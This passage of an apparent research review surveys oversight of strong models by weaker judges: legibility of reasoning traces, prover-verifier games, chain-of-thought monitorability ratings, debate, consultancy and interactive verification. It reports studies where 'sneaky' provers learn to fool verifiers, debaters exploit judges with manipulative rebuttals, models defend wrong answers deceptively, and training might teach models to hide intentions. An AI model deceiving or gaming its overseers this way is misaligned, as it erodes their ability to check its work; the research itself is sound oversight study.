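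| Model | Accuracy | MATH | GPQA | LSAT | Overall transfer rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 34.7 | 50.3 | 44.1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 35.9 | 50.9 | 44.0 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 60.0 | 67.1 | 56.5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 54.9 | 63.3 | 52.6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (32B) | 68 | 40.6 | 47.3 | 41.9 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 41.6 | 52.7 | 49.1 | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 34.2 | 50.5 | 40.6 | 12 |
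| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 57.7 | 67.4 | 55.9 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 43.0 | 56.0 | 44.9 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 44.6 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 50.3 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 39.1 | 50.1 | 46.0 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, is the most accurate of the 12 models but ranks eleventh in transfer utility. The table only partly supports their conclusion that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is third in accuracy and first in transfer, and DeepSeek-R1 is also strong on both. Mistral AI's Magistral-Small has the lowest transfer utility but is only seventh in accuracy.

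The correlation of −0.39 also makes the conflict look stronger than it is, because it pools 36 results, one for each model on each test. The models are much more accurate on MATH than on GPQA, but transfer utility is lower on MATH, partly because a weak model can guess on GPQA's multiple-choice questions. This difference between the tests makes the pooled correlation more negative. Within each test, the published scores give rank correlations of only about −0.25 (MATH), −0.13 (GPQA) and −0.06 (LSAT). With 12 models, none of these is clearly different from zero.

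Two features of the design could lower the correlation further. First, each model had at most 8,192 tokens to reason and answer. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B wrote 6,816 tokens on average for GPQA, so the limit may have cut off many of its traces and contributed to its low accuracy there (29%). Second, it is unclear which questions were used. The paper's main text limits the comparison to problems that all 12 models solved, but its appendix describes scoring each model on every problem that model solved. If the appendix is right, a less accurate model's score would come from easier problems, which a weak model can also finish more easily.

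### Length and stated answers

Longer traces tend to have higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68. Google's Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens and OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716, so a trace that helps a weak reader more can be eight times as long. This matters for a small judge whose main advantage is its low cost. Length explains only part of the difference in utility, since the rankings before and after correcting for length still agree fairly well across all the results (0.73). But on MATH and GPQA taken alone, the agreement is only about 0.4.

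A trace can also have high transfer utility because the answer appears early and the weak model copies it. About 16% of the correct MATH traces contain the answer in their first half. When the researchers excluded every opening that contained the answer, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on LSAT. With these excluded, OpenReasoning-32B came first on all three tests, and GPT-OSS-120B came last on MATH and GPQA. So early answers explain much of Kimi's lead, but GPT-OSS-120B's low rank probably doesn't depend on them.

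The rankings depend less on which model reads the traces. Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B produced very similar rankings, as did several larger models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

An overseer mainly needs to understand traces that lead to wrong answers, but the main measure excludes them. In a separate test, Roytburg and colleagues gave weak models the openings of such traces. The weak models' accuracy fell by about 33 percentage points on average, but the rankings of the models that wrote the traces stayed similar, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.81. Weak models were therefore more likely to recover from a mistake in a trace if the model that wrote it usually writes usable steps.

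Ordinary training may do little to encourage such steps. Roytburg and colleagues scored the same traces with three reward models, whose scores are used in training. On problems that every reasoning model had solved, the scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility.

### From finishing a trace to judging it

Continuing a trace and finding a mistake in it are different skills, so Roytburg and colleagues also used Phi-3-Mini, Llama-3.2-1B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3-7B as verifiers. Each read a question and a full trace, then replied yes if it judged the reasoning fully correct and no if it found any mistake. The verifiers wrote no reasoning of their own.

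Some of the wrong traces contained natural errors, on problems that most of the reasoning models had failed. For others, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planted a mistake in the middle of a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer. The researchers measured precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong, and recall, which here equals the true negative rate.

On MATH, Phi-3-Mini's precision was higher for models with higher transfer utility. Across 11 models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90 with planted errors and 0.87 with natural ones. For recall, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.71, respectively. After a correction for length, the correlation with precision was still 0.84 for planted errors but fell to 0.48 for natural ones.

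The table shows Phi-3-Mini's results on MATH traces from seven of the models, in per cent.

| Model that wrote the trace | Transfer utility | Precision, planted | Recall, planted | Precision, natural | Recall, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 60.0 | 100.0 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9 | 99.1 | 82.6 | 88.5 | 81.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 52.8 | 97.1 | 75.5 | 94.9 | 84.5 |
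| Gemma-3-27B | 40.1 | 94.7 | 77.0 | 78.9 | 75.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.9 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34.7 | 90.4 | 77.2 | 71.8 | 34.9 |
| Magistral-Small | 34.2 | 93.5 | 70.4 | 80.9 | 53.0 |

With planted errors, precision was above 85% for every model, so the correlation of 0.90 is based on fairly small differences. The gap was larger with natural errors. Phi-3-Mini caught 73% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's wrong traces but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's, although the two models have similar accuracy on MATH (93% and 96%). Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers catch fewer errors as generators get stronger, but the Phi-3-Mini results suggest that generators of similar strength can still differ a lot in how easily a small verifier catches their errors.

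But the other verifiers don't confirm this. OLMo-3-7B caught only 23% of Kimi's natural errors and 14% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Across all the models, its recall on natural errors barely correlated with transfer utility (0.14). The 1-billion-parameter Llama did no better than chance on MATH, and its recall on planted errors was lower for models with higher transfer utility. The natural errors may also include traces cut off at the 8,192-token limit, which a verifier can reject without finding any mistake in the reasoning.

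Phi-3-Mini's results also bear on whether a judge must be able to solve the problem. It solved only 21% of the MATH problems on its own, but as a verifier it reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5% with planted errors and 79.3% with natural ones. The gap between solving and verifying is probably smaller than it looks, because the prompt told models both to reason step by step and to output only the final answer, which may have lowered Phi's score as a solver.

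### Logic puzzles and science questions

On LSAT with planted errors, transfer utility correlated with Phi-3-Mini's precision (0.82) but not its recall (−0.32, which could be chance). Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with high transfer utility, but it wasn't better at finding their mistakes. It caught no more than 42% of the planted errors for any model, so an operator would spend less time on false alarms but still miss most of the wrong answers.

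On GPQA, no link remained after the correction for length. For example, the correlation with Phi-3-Mini's precision on planted errors dropped from 0.77 to −0.09. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to the kind of knowledge the questions require. A judge can check a line of algebra by working it out again, but it can't check a fact about chemistry from the trace alone.

This explanation agrees with the research on fact-checking, where a small model could confirm only what it had already learned. All three verifiers were nearly guessing on GPQA, with balanced accuracies between 51% and 57%, so it may also simply be that no property of the traces could predict their success very well. Both explanations can be true, since missing knowledge would explain why the verifiers guessed.

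All of these links are correlations over at most 11 models, which differ in much more than legibility. A model with high transfer utility might also make cruder mistakes or write in a style closer to the verifier's training data. Roytburg and colleagues say they haven't shown that raising transfer utility would make traces easier to check. Testing that would require changing how a model writes and then measuring whether judges improve.

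### Training models to write checkable solutions

In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did change how a model writes. Their paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, adapted a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores each solution on how likely it is to be correct.

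Training goes in rounds. First, the verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Then the prover learns by reinforcement under two prompts. It earns a reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution under the "helpful" prompt, or with a wrong one under the "sneaky" prompt. The next verifier trains on solutions from both, so its training data includes the wrong solutions that convinced the previous verifier.

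Suppose the verifier scores a solution 0.6 above the average for that problem. If the solution is correct, it earns 0.6 with the helpful prompt and −0.6 with the sneaky one. If it is wrong, these rewards are reversed. A solution that scores below average gets −1 whether or not it is correct, so the prover has to be convincing before correctness affects its reward.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem several times and became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at checking them. So longer text doesn't always help a reader, even though longer traces had higher transfer utility.

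The contractors could check solutions from the game's prover about as well as the starting model's, and the prover solved far more problems. But it was less accurate than the prover trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They were surprised that training against a small model made solutions easier for people to check. Sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, but the researchers describe that test as a pilot study with design flaws.

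Training worked when the verifier had been pretrained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to pretrain the prover. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier can't check the solutions at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, but they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

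This is better evidence about cause than a correlation over 11 models, because the researchers changed the training and saw legibility change. The training method also guards against fluent but wrong solutions, since the verifier is repeatedly trained on them. However, the experiment covers only one set of easy problems, and both kinds of training depend on an answer key, which real oversight lacks.

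Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could turn the first one's reasoning into a readable solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) follows this idea by keeping the solver fixed and training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The paper reports more legible solutions with no loss of accuracy, but it judges legibility only qualitatively and leaves tests with people to future work. It also suggests that the original legibility tax could have another cause, because the prover had to write its solution without a chain of thought first.

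### Ratings of legibility and coverage

Asking a strong model whether a trace is legible would take much less compute than running millions of continuations. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote a prompt for this in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). The prompt has a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in most of their tests, give each trace two scores from 0 to 4. The legibility score measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the text, and the coverage score measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer.

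In one of their examples, the task is to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4. A trace that contains only √25 = 5 gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage, because it skips the steps that lead to 25. A complete explanation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage, because the question is in English. As a check, the researchers scrambled some traces, which lowered their legibility scores, and removed steps from others, which lowered their coverage scores.

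On difficult problems that the models had solved, all five models tested scored at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% and 98.1%. These scores hardly differ, but on MATH the transfer utility of GPT-OSS-120B is 34.7% and that of DeepSeek-R1 is 54.9%.

The two studies used different problems, but their results probably differ mainly because the traces had different readers. Coverage allows a trace to skip steps that would be trivial for the person asking, who may be an expert if the question is graduate-level science. Phi-3-Mini may be unable to fill in those steps. Emmons and colleagues also note that the rating model's own abilities affect which steps it expects to see. High ratings are therefore good evidence that a capable reader can follow a trace, but little evidence that a small judge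 can use it.

Emmons and colleagues advise against training models to score well on these ratings, because a model might learn to satisfy the rater while its text became a worse guide to its reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues raise a similar concern that training the chain of thought itself might teach a model to hide its intentions. A separate translator avoids some of this risk because it leaves the original reasoning unchanged.

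### Reasoning that outsiders can't read

All 12 models in the transfer experiment are open. Roytburg and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their providers return only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic's documentation describes the visible thinking text as a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and many of its models omit even the summary by default. A summary can leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong, so it may give a judge less to check than a trace from an open model would.

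The companies can still read the full traces, but doing so may become less useful. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

An outside overseer can still ask a closed model for a written solution and have a small judge check it. As in the prover-verifier game, the solution can be easy to check without showing how the model reached its answer.

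## Small judges that hear arguments or ask questions

A judge that only reads a reasoning trace can't ask about a step it doubts, and nobody tells it what the trace omits. A weak judge might do better if the stronger model had to answer its questions or debate an equally strong opponent. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems debate in front of a weaker judge. They hoped that the winning strategy for both would be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

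### One question, three procedures

One question Kenton and colleagues used was whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. It isn't. According to the article that comes with the question, the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins the common hepatic duct.

In direct answering, the judge sees the question and two options, true and false, and picks one. It gets no help from a stronger model and doesn't see the article.

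In consultancy, a stronger model (the consultant) that has read the article argues for one answer. The researchers run every question twice, with the consultant defending the right answer once and the wrong answer once. For example, a consultant defending "true" might say that the cystic duct is part of the common bile duct, and the judge can then ask why two ducts that join should count as one. After three rounds, the judge picks an answer.

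In debate, two copies of the stronger model defend opposite answers. In the debate on this question, both quoted the same sentence from the article. One argued that the cystic duct is a component of the common bile duct and therefore the same thing, while the other argued that the sentence describes separate structures. Each debater had up to 150 words per turn over three rounds and could respond to the other. A program marked which quotations matched the article word for word. The judge asked no questions and gave its verdict after reading the transcript.

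A judge in a consultancy has to come up with the objection on its own, while a judge in a debate only has to recognise that the opponent's objection is a good one.

### Debate against direct answering

Kenton and colleagues compared these procedures on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the advisers had a text that the judge couldn't see. In five others, the advisers and the judge had the same information. Those five covered exam questions, common misconceptions, formal logic, graduate science and school mathematics. The ninth task used images. Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, was the adviser in the main experiments and one of the four judges.

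Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believes the consultant scores 50%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, however, stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate.

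Direct answering is the more important comparison, because it needs no advisers at all.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden from the judge | Debate against direct answering, same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

Debate clearly helped only when the advisers had a text that the judge lacked, and every judge did best when given the text directly. Much of debate's benefit therefore seems to come from passing information to the judge. Gemma 7B, the only small judge, gained nothing in either setting. The researchers think it was too weak to learn much from the transcripts, which can run to 900 words. When they added six worked examples to the prompt, it failed to give usable answers to debates on three of the tasks. Gemma 7B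 dates from early 2024, and newer small models can handle much longer texts, so this result may be out of date.

The strongest judge also made mistakes that a good argument should have prevented. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 on formal logic, the judge made a logical error, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's case. In half of the 12 on common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous, and the debater for the wrong answer had interpreted it in its own favour.

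### Advisers that choose their own side

An adviser in real use would normally argue for the answer it believes, as the consultant does in open consultancy. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those with shared information and 71% of those with images. The judges found it equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. This gives them a balanced accuracy of 50%, so they add nothing to the consultant's own accuracy.

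In open debate, one debater chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it. Judges followed the chosen answer less often than in open consultancy, where a single adviser argues for the answer it chooses. They were somewhat less accurate when the chosen answer was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. On questions with a hidden text, open consultancy still produced higher overall accuracy because the adviser was right 88% of the time, but catching mistakes matters more for oversight.

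### Chain of thought for the judge

The standard prompt told the judges to state only their answer. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues told them to explain their reasoning first and weigh the strengths and weaknesses of the arguments. Their charts, broken down by judge and task, show no consistent benefit and sometimes a loss. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writing its own reasoning may disregard the better reasoning in the transcript.

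The researchers prompted these judges to reason but did not train them to. Thinking mode later raised small Qwen3 judges' accuracy by about 10 points when they compared two answers, so the result may not hold for small models trained to reason. The logic debates are a reason to expect some improvement, because the judge was shown the right objection but failed to reason through it. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that judges would improve if trained on debates, since ordinary training rarely includes debates.

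### A critic that can agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is a more recent test, using problems whose solutions a program can check. A strong model writes a solution and argues for it. The same model, in a separate role as critic, says whether it agrees and explains why. Neither side has to defend something it thinks is false. A weaker judge reads the exchange, then accepts or rejects the solution.

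The problems were 976 competition programming tasks and 120 abstract grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the model that wrote the solution. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for identifying correct solutions and the F1 score for identifying wrong ones.

| Debaters | Judge | Problems | Debaters solve | Judge solves | Change in macro-F1 |
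|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The three large gains came mostly from catching more errors. The share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points but remained statistically significant.

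The only small judge, Qwen3-4B, gained nothing. Judges gained when the critic was better than they were at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Qwen3.5-35B solved many more problems than Qwen3-4B but was not clearly better at judging them, so it could give little useful advice. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain the result, since the 4B judge was 13 points behind its debaters and the 35B judge, which gained 14 points, was only 8.5 behind.

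The judges that gained nothing also verified claims much less often once a critic joined the exchange, and they treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. The weak critics and the reduced checking occurred in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs.

They also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one critique provides most of the benefit for less money. An operator could test the critic and the judge separately on problems with known answers before paying for either.

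### Debate during training, and with people as judges

Rebuttals may matter more when models learn from the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on verdicts from a deliberately weakened judge, which saw an answer alone, with a critique, or with a critique and a rebuttal. Its verdicts stayed most reliable when it saw both the critique and the rebuttal, and least reliable when it saw the answer alone. The trained models' accuracy on validation problems ranked the same way. Models trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal reached nearly the same accuracy as models trained with the standard judge and only a critique.

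A likely reason is that a critic in training learns what sways the judge, and a rebuttal lets the other side respond. But the rebuttals became manipulative too, with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment in which training with a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

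One study compared people with language models as judges. Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself on little-known scientific and technical developments, and each judge chose between two statements before and after reading. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but stayed about the same with a single consultant (51.3% before and 48.8% after). GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Three of the model judges had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. In most settings, models didn't gain as people did, and panels of several models didn't significantly improve on their initial accuracy either.

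GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at about 85%, so they had less room to improve. Even so, a debate that fails with a small model as judge might still work with a human judge, which weakens the case for using small models as stand-ins for human overseers.

### A verifier that asks questions

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) let the judge, called the verifier, ask questions. A prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five short claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover defends that claim or changes its answer, and the verifier chooses again. If the verifier has not reached a decision after twelve turns, the answer counts as rejected.

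An answer counts as trusted only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. In the standard version, the verifier can accept immediately, so a trusted answer may never have been challenged. A stricter version requires at least one challenge.

The researchers use three measures. Coverage is the share of answers that the system trusts, and precision is the share of trusted answers that are correct. The gap is precision minus the accuracy of the remaining answers. For example, a system might trust 60 of 100 answers. If 54 of those 60 are correct, and 20 of the other 40 are, then coverage is 60%, precision is 90% and the gap is 90 − 50 = 40 points.

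The table covers 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder test of expert knowledge.

| Prover | Verifier | Questions | Coverage | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 77% | 84.2% | +32.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5, must challenge | GPQA | 65% | 89.9% | +29.1 |
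| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 43% | 97.6% | +34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | 57% | 97.3% | +6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 31% | 15.2% | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 52% | 59.0% | +27.9 |

High precision alone doesn't show that the verifier helped. The Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that Flash-Lite trusted were right 97.3% of the time, but the ones it didn't trust were still right 90.7% of the time. The one large gap on HLE came from a verifier that is a leading model, so it isn't evidence about weak judges. All the verifiers are proprietary, and none is known to be small in the sense used here.

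A system can also find reliable answers without a verifier by asking the prover the same question eight times and trusting the answer only if it is the same every time. For Sonnet on GPQA, this gave 72% coverage and 91.5% precision, which is better than the standard verifier but took more than twice as many calls. The two methods catch different errors. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 12 questions, and Haiku did not trust the answer on 8 of them. Haiku also did not trust the answer on 27 of the 130 questions that Sonnet got right every time.

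In a follow-up, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) split the same HLE runs by whether Sonnet's first answer was right. Haiku accepted 24 of the 96 right answers and 134 of the 417 wrong ones without a change. If everything else counts as a rejection, its true positive rate was 25% and its true negative rate 68%, for a balanced accuracy of 46%. On GPQA, it accepted 101 of 151 right answers and 7 of 47 wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 76%.

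The negative gap is uncertain because its 95% interval, −13.9 to +0.1, just includes zero. The data show that Haiku's acceptance carried no useful information on HLE, but they don't show that its rejection was a better sign than its acceptance. The size of the GPQA gap for Sonnet and Haiku is also uncertain, since the follow-up found 42 points instead of 32, though both are large.

### Knowing what to ask

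Sedoc and colleagues attribute the negative gap to the limits of Haiku's knowledge. Haiku needs some knowledge of a subject to detect a doubtful claim and challenge it. It may therefore have challenged answers on questions it could partly evaluate and accepted answers on those it couldn't evaluate at all, which were also the ones Sonnet was most likely to get wrong.

This can select the wrong cases even when the verifier's challenges work. Suppose, for example, that Haiku has some relevant knowledge for 80 of 100 questions and none for the other 20.

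| Haiku's knowledge | Right answers | Of those, trusted | Wrong answers | Of those, trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| some (80 questions) | 20 | 4 | 60 | 6 |
| none (20 questions) | 1 | 1 | 19 | 19 |

Where Haiku has some knowledge, it is twice as likely to trust a right answer as a wrong one (20% against 10%). But overall, only 5 of the 30 answers it trusts are right (17%), compared with 16 of the 70 it doesn't trust (23%). Trusted answers are therefore right about 6 points less often, which is close to the real gap. Zhang and colleagues treat this as only one possible explanation, because testing it would require a record of what the verifier challenged and what it checked.

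A judge can ask some useful questions with little specialist knowledge. In one consultancy run by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant had to argue that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996 instead of 2016. The judge asked for the program, the player and a source. The consultant named a program, Handtalk, but no opponent, then claimed that records from the period were hard to find. The judge noticed the evasion and chose 2016. To do this, the judge only had to know that such a victory would have left a record. The judge was Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the consultant, and a weaker judge might not have thought to ask.

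Sedoc and colleagues likewise argue that a verifier needs less knowledge to question faulty reasoning than to question false facts. They cite GPT-5.4-mini's perfect precision on chemistry, where one wrong sign can break a derivation. This is weak support, because the model trusted only about 15 of the 93 chemistry answers (16%).

Deliberate deception may be no harder to catch than an honest mistake. Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the right answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 false defences (6%), or 18 (9%) when Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model. It accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes, although that figure is based on only 47 mistakes. The honest mistakes were probably on harder questions, where Haiku also knew less.

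A judge can avoid having to guess what is suspicious if the task allows random checks. To check a claimed product of two large matrices, for example, it can multiply both sides by a random vector and see whether the results match. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, however persuasive the adviser is. Zhang and colleagues work out what such checks guarantee for a human verifier, but the same formulas apply to a small model:

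chance that a false claim passes n checks ≤ (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ

chance that a true claim passes n checks ≥ (a·c)ⁿ

Here c is the chance that the judge carries out a check correctly, q is the chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and a is the chance that the adviser supplies what the check needs. When q is 50% and a and c are both about 99%, five checks accept a wrong matrix product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. More checks catch more false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail.

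Random checks are less useful when an error can hide in one of many places. If a conference timetable has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one, a random check has only a 1% chance of picking the broken one. With c = 0.9, it takes 332 checks to bring the chance of accepting the faulty timetable below 5%, so going through the whole list would be quicker. Expert questions in ordinary prose usually don't come with a complete list of things to check. Haiku had to choose its own challenges on HLE, and nobody can calculate the chance that a wrong answer would fail them.

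## What small models can do in cheap oversight

A weak judge's acceptance can be worthless on very hard questions, as Claude Haiku's was on Humanity's Last Exam. An overseer shouldn't let such a model make the final decision, but the model can still comment on an answer and leave the revision to the stronger model, or settle the cases it is sure about and pass the rest to a stronger judge. The small model costs little to run in either role. Most of the expense comes from testing its suggestions in the first and running the stronger judge in the second.

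### Commenting on a stronger model's answers

A critic can be useful without knowing the right answer. In the grocery example, it could write "check that you have included every payment" without working out that the total is $57. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) began by testing this idea without any training. A strong model answered a question, a weak model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it after reading the comment.

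Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) commented on answers by Phi-4 (14 billion) to questions from GPQA Diamond and from IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows explicit instructions. Qwen3-1.7B commented on Qwen3-8B's solutions to 60 AIME competition problems, with both models in thinking mode. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in a single attempt, then the percentage answered correctly in at least one of 16 attempts.

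| Test | One attempt | One attempt, revised | Any of 16 | Any of 16, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

With one attempt, the gain is about three questions on GPQA and two on AIME, so only the IFEval result is clearly more than chance. The gains over 16 attempts are larger but mean less. A user without an answer key can't tell which of the 16 answers is right, and a comment that only makes the strong model vary its answers will also raise the 16-attempt score.

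Each revised answer also takes two calls to the strong model. Eight revised answers therefore take about as much compute as 16 unrevised ones, and they did slightly worse on AIME (85.0% against 86.7%). They did a little better on GPQA (86.4% against 83.8%) and much better on IFEval (88.1% against 77.8%).

The researchers reused Phi-4-mini's comments to test whether a comment's content matters. For each question, they chose one comment and attached it to all of Phi-4's answers. The "best" comment had earlier turned a wrong answer into a right one, the "worst" had done the reverse, and a third was chosen at random. On GPQA with 16 attempts, the score was 92.4% with the best comment, 87.4% with the random one, 83.3% with the worst, and 83.8% with no comment. A misleading comment thus removed the whole benefit. The best comment has an unfair advantage, though, because the researchers used the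 answer key to choose it and it may contain the answer.

On IFEval, even the worst comments raised the score to 88.0%, 10 points higher than with no comment. Most of that gain probably comes from making the strong model reread the instructions. The experiment did not test revision without a comment, so it can't show how much the critic adds.

### Training on the comments

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model towards what it would write after reading a comment. It answers each training question eight times, the critic comments on every answer, and the strong model revises. A comment stays in the training set only if the revised answer is correct and the comment also meets a rubric for relevance and usefulness. The training then compares the model with itself at each token t of its original answer:

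loss = Σₜ KL( p(next token | question, answer so far) ‖ p(next token | question, comment, answer so far) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they match. Suppose the model would mention the tip next with probability 0.2 without the comment and 0.6 with it. If we count only two outcomes, mentioning the tip or not, the divergence is 0.2·log(0.2/0.6) + 0.8·log(0.8/0.4), or 0.33. Training reduces it by moving the 0.2 towards the 0.6, so that the model eventually mentions the tip without the comment. After each round, the model writes new answers and the critic comments on those.

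Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there. For science questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model criticised a 4-billion-parameter one, whose average on 121 held-out questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% partway through training, then fell to 39.3% by the end. The paper reports the peak, which the researchers found using the same 121 questions that measure the gain.

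The filter is a bigger problem for oversight, because it needs the right answer to every training question. A developer with those answers could also reward the strong model for correct answers, without a critic. The reported results compare the trained model only with the same model before training, so they don't show that the comments beat this simpler approach.

### Hints in the middle of a solution

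In *Woodpecker Distillation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a program cuts a strong model's solution after 100, 200 and 400 tokens, and at each cut a weak model writes 16 hints of at most 16 tokens. The strong model continues from each hint, and an answer checker marks the result. The paper presents the weak model as a tool for diagnosing "reasoning bugs" in the stronger one, although the weak model doesn't search for the faulty step.

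The weak model was Gemma-3-4B and the strong one was Qwen3-4B. They are about the same size, but on five mathematics tests Gemma solved 36.8% of the problems and Qwen solved 53.4%. The hints helped Qwen correct few of its failed solutions. When Qwen continued its failed solutions 16 times without a hint, it solved 24.2% of those problems at least once, compared with 26.2% with hints. The largest reported gain, from 57.1% to 61.9% on AIME 2025, is one extra problem out of 21.

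The training uses only the cuts where some hints led to a right answer and others to a wrong one. Let p₊ be the average probability of a token after the successful hints, p₋ its probability after the unsuccessful ones, and p₀ its probability with no hint. Leaving aside a cap on extreme values, the target probability is

q ∝ p₀ · (p₊ / p₋)²

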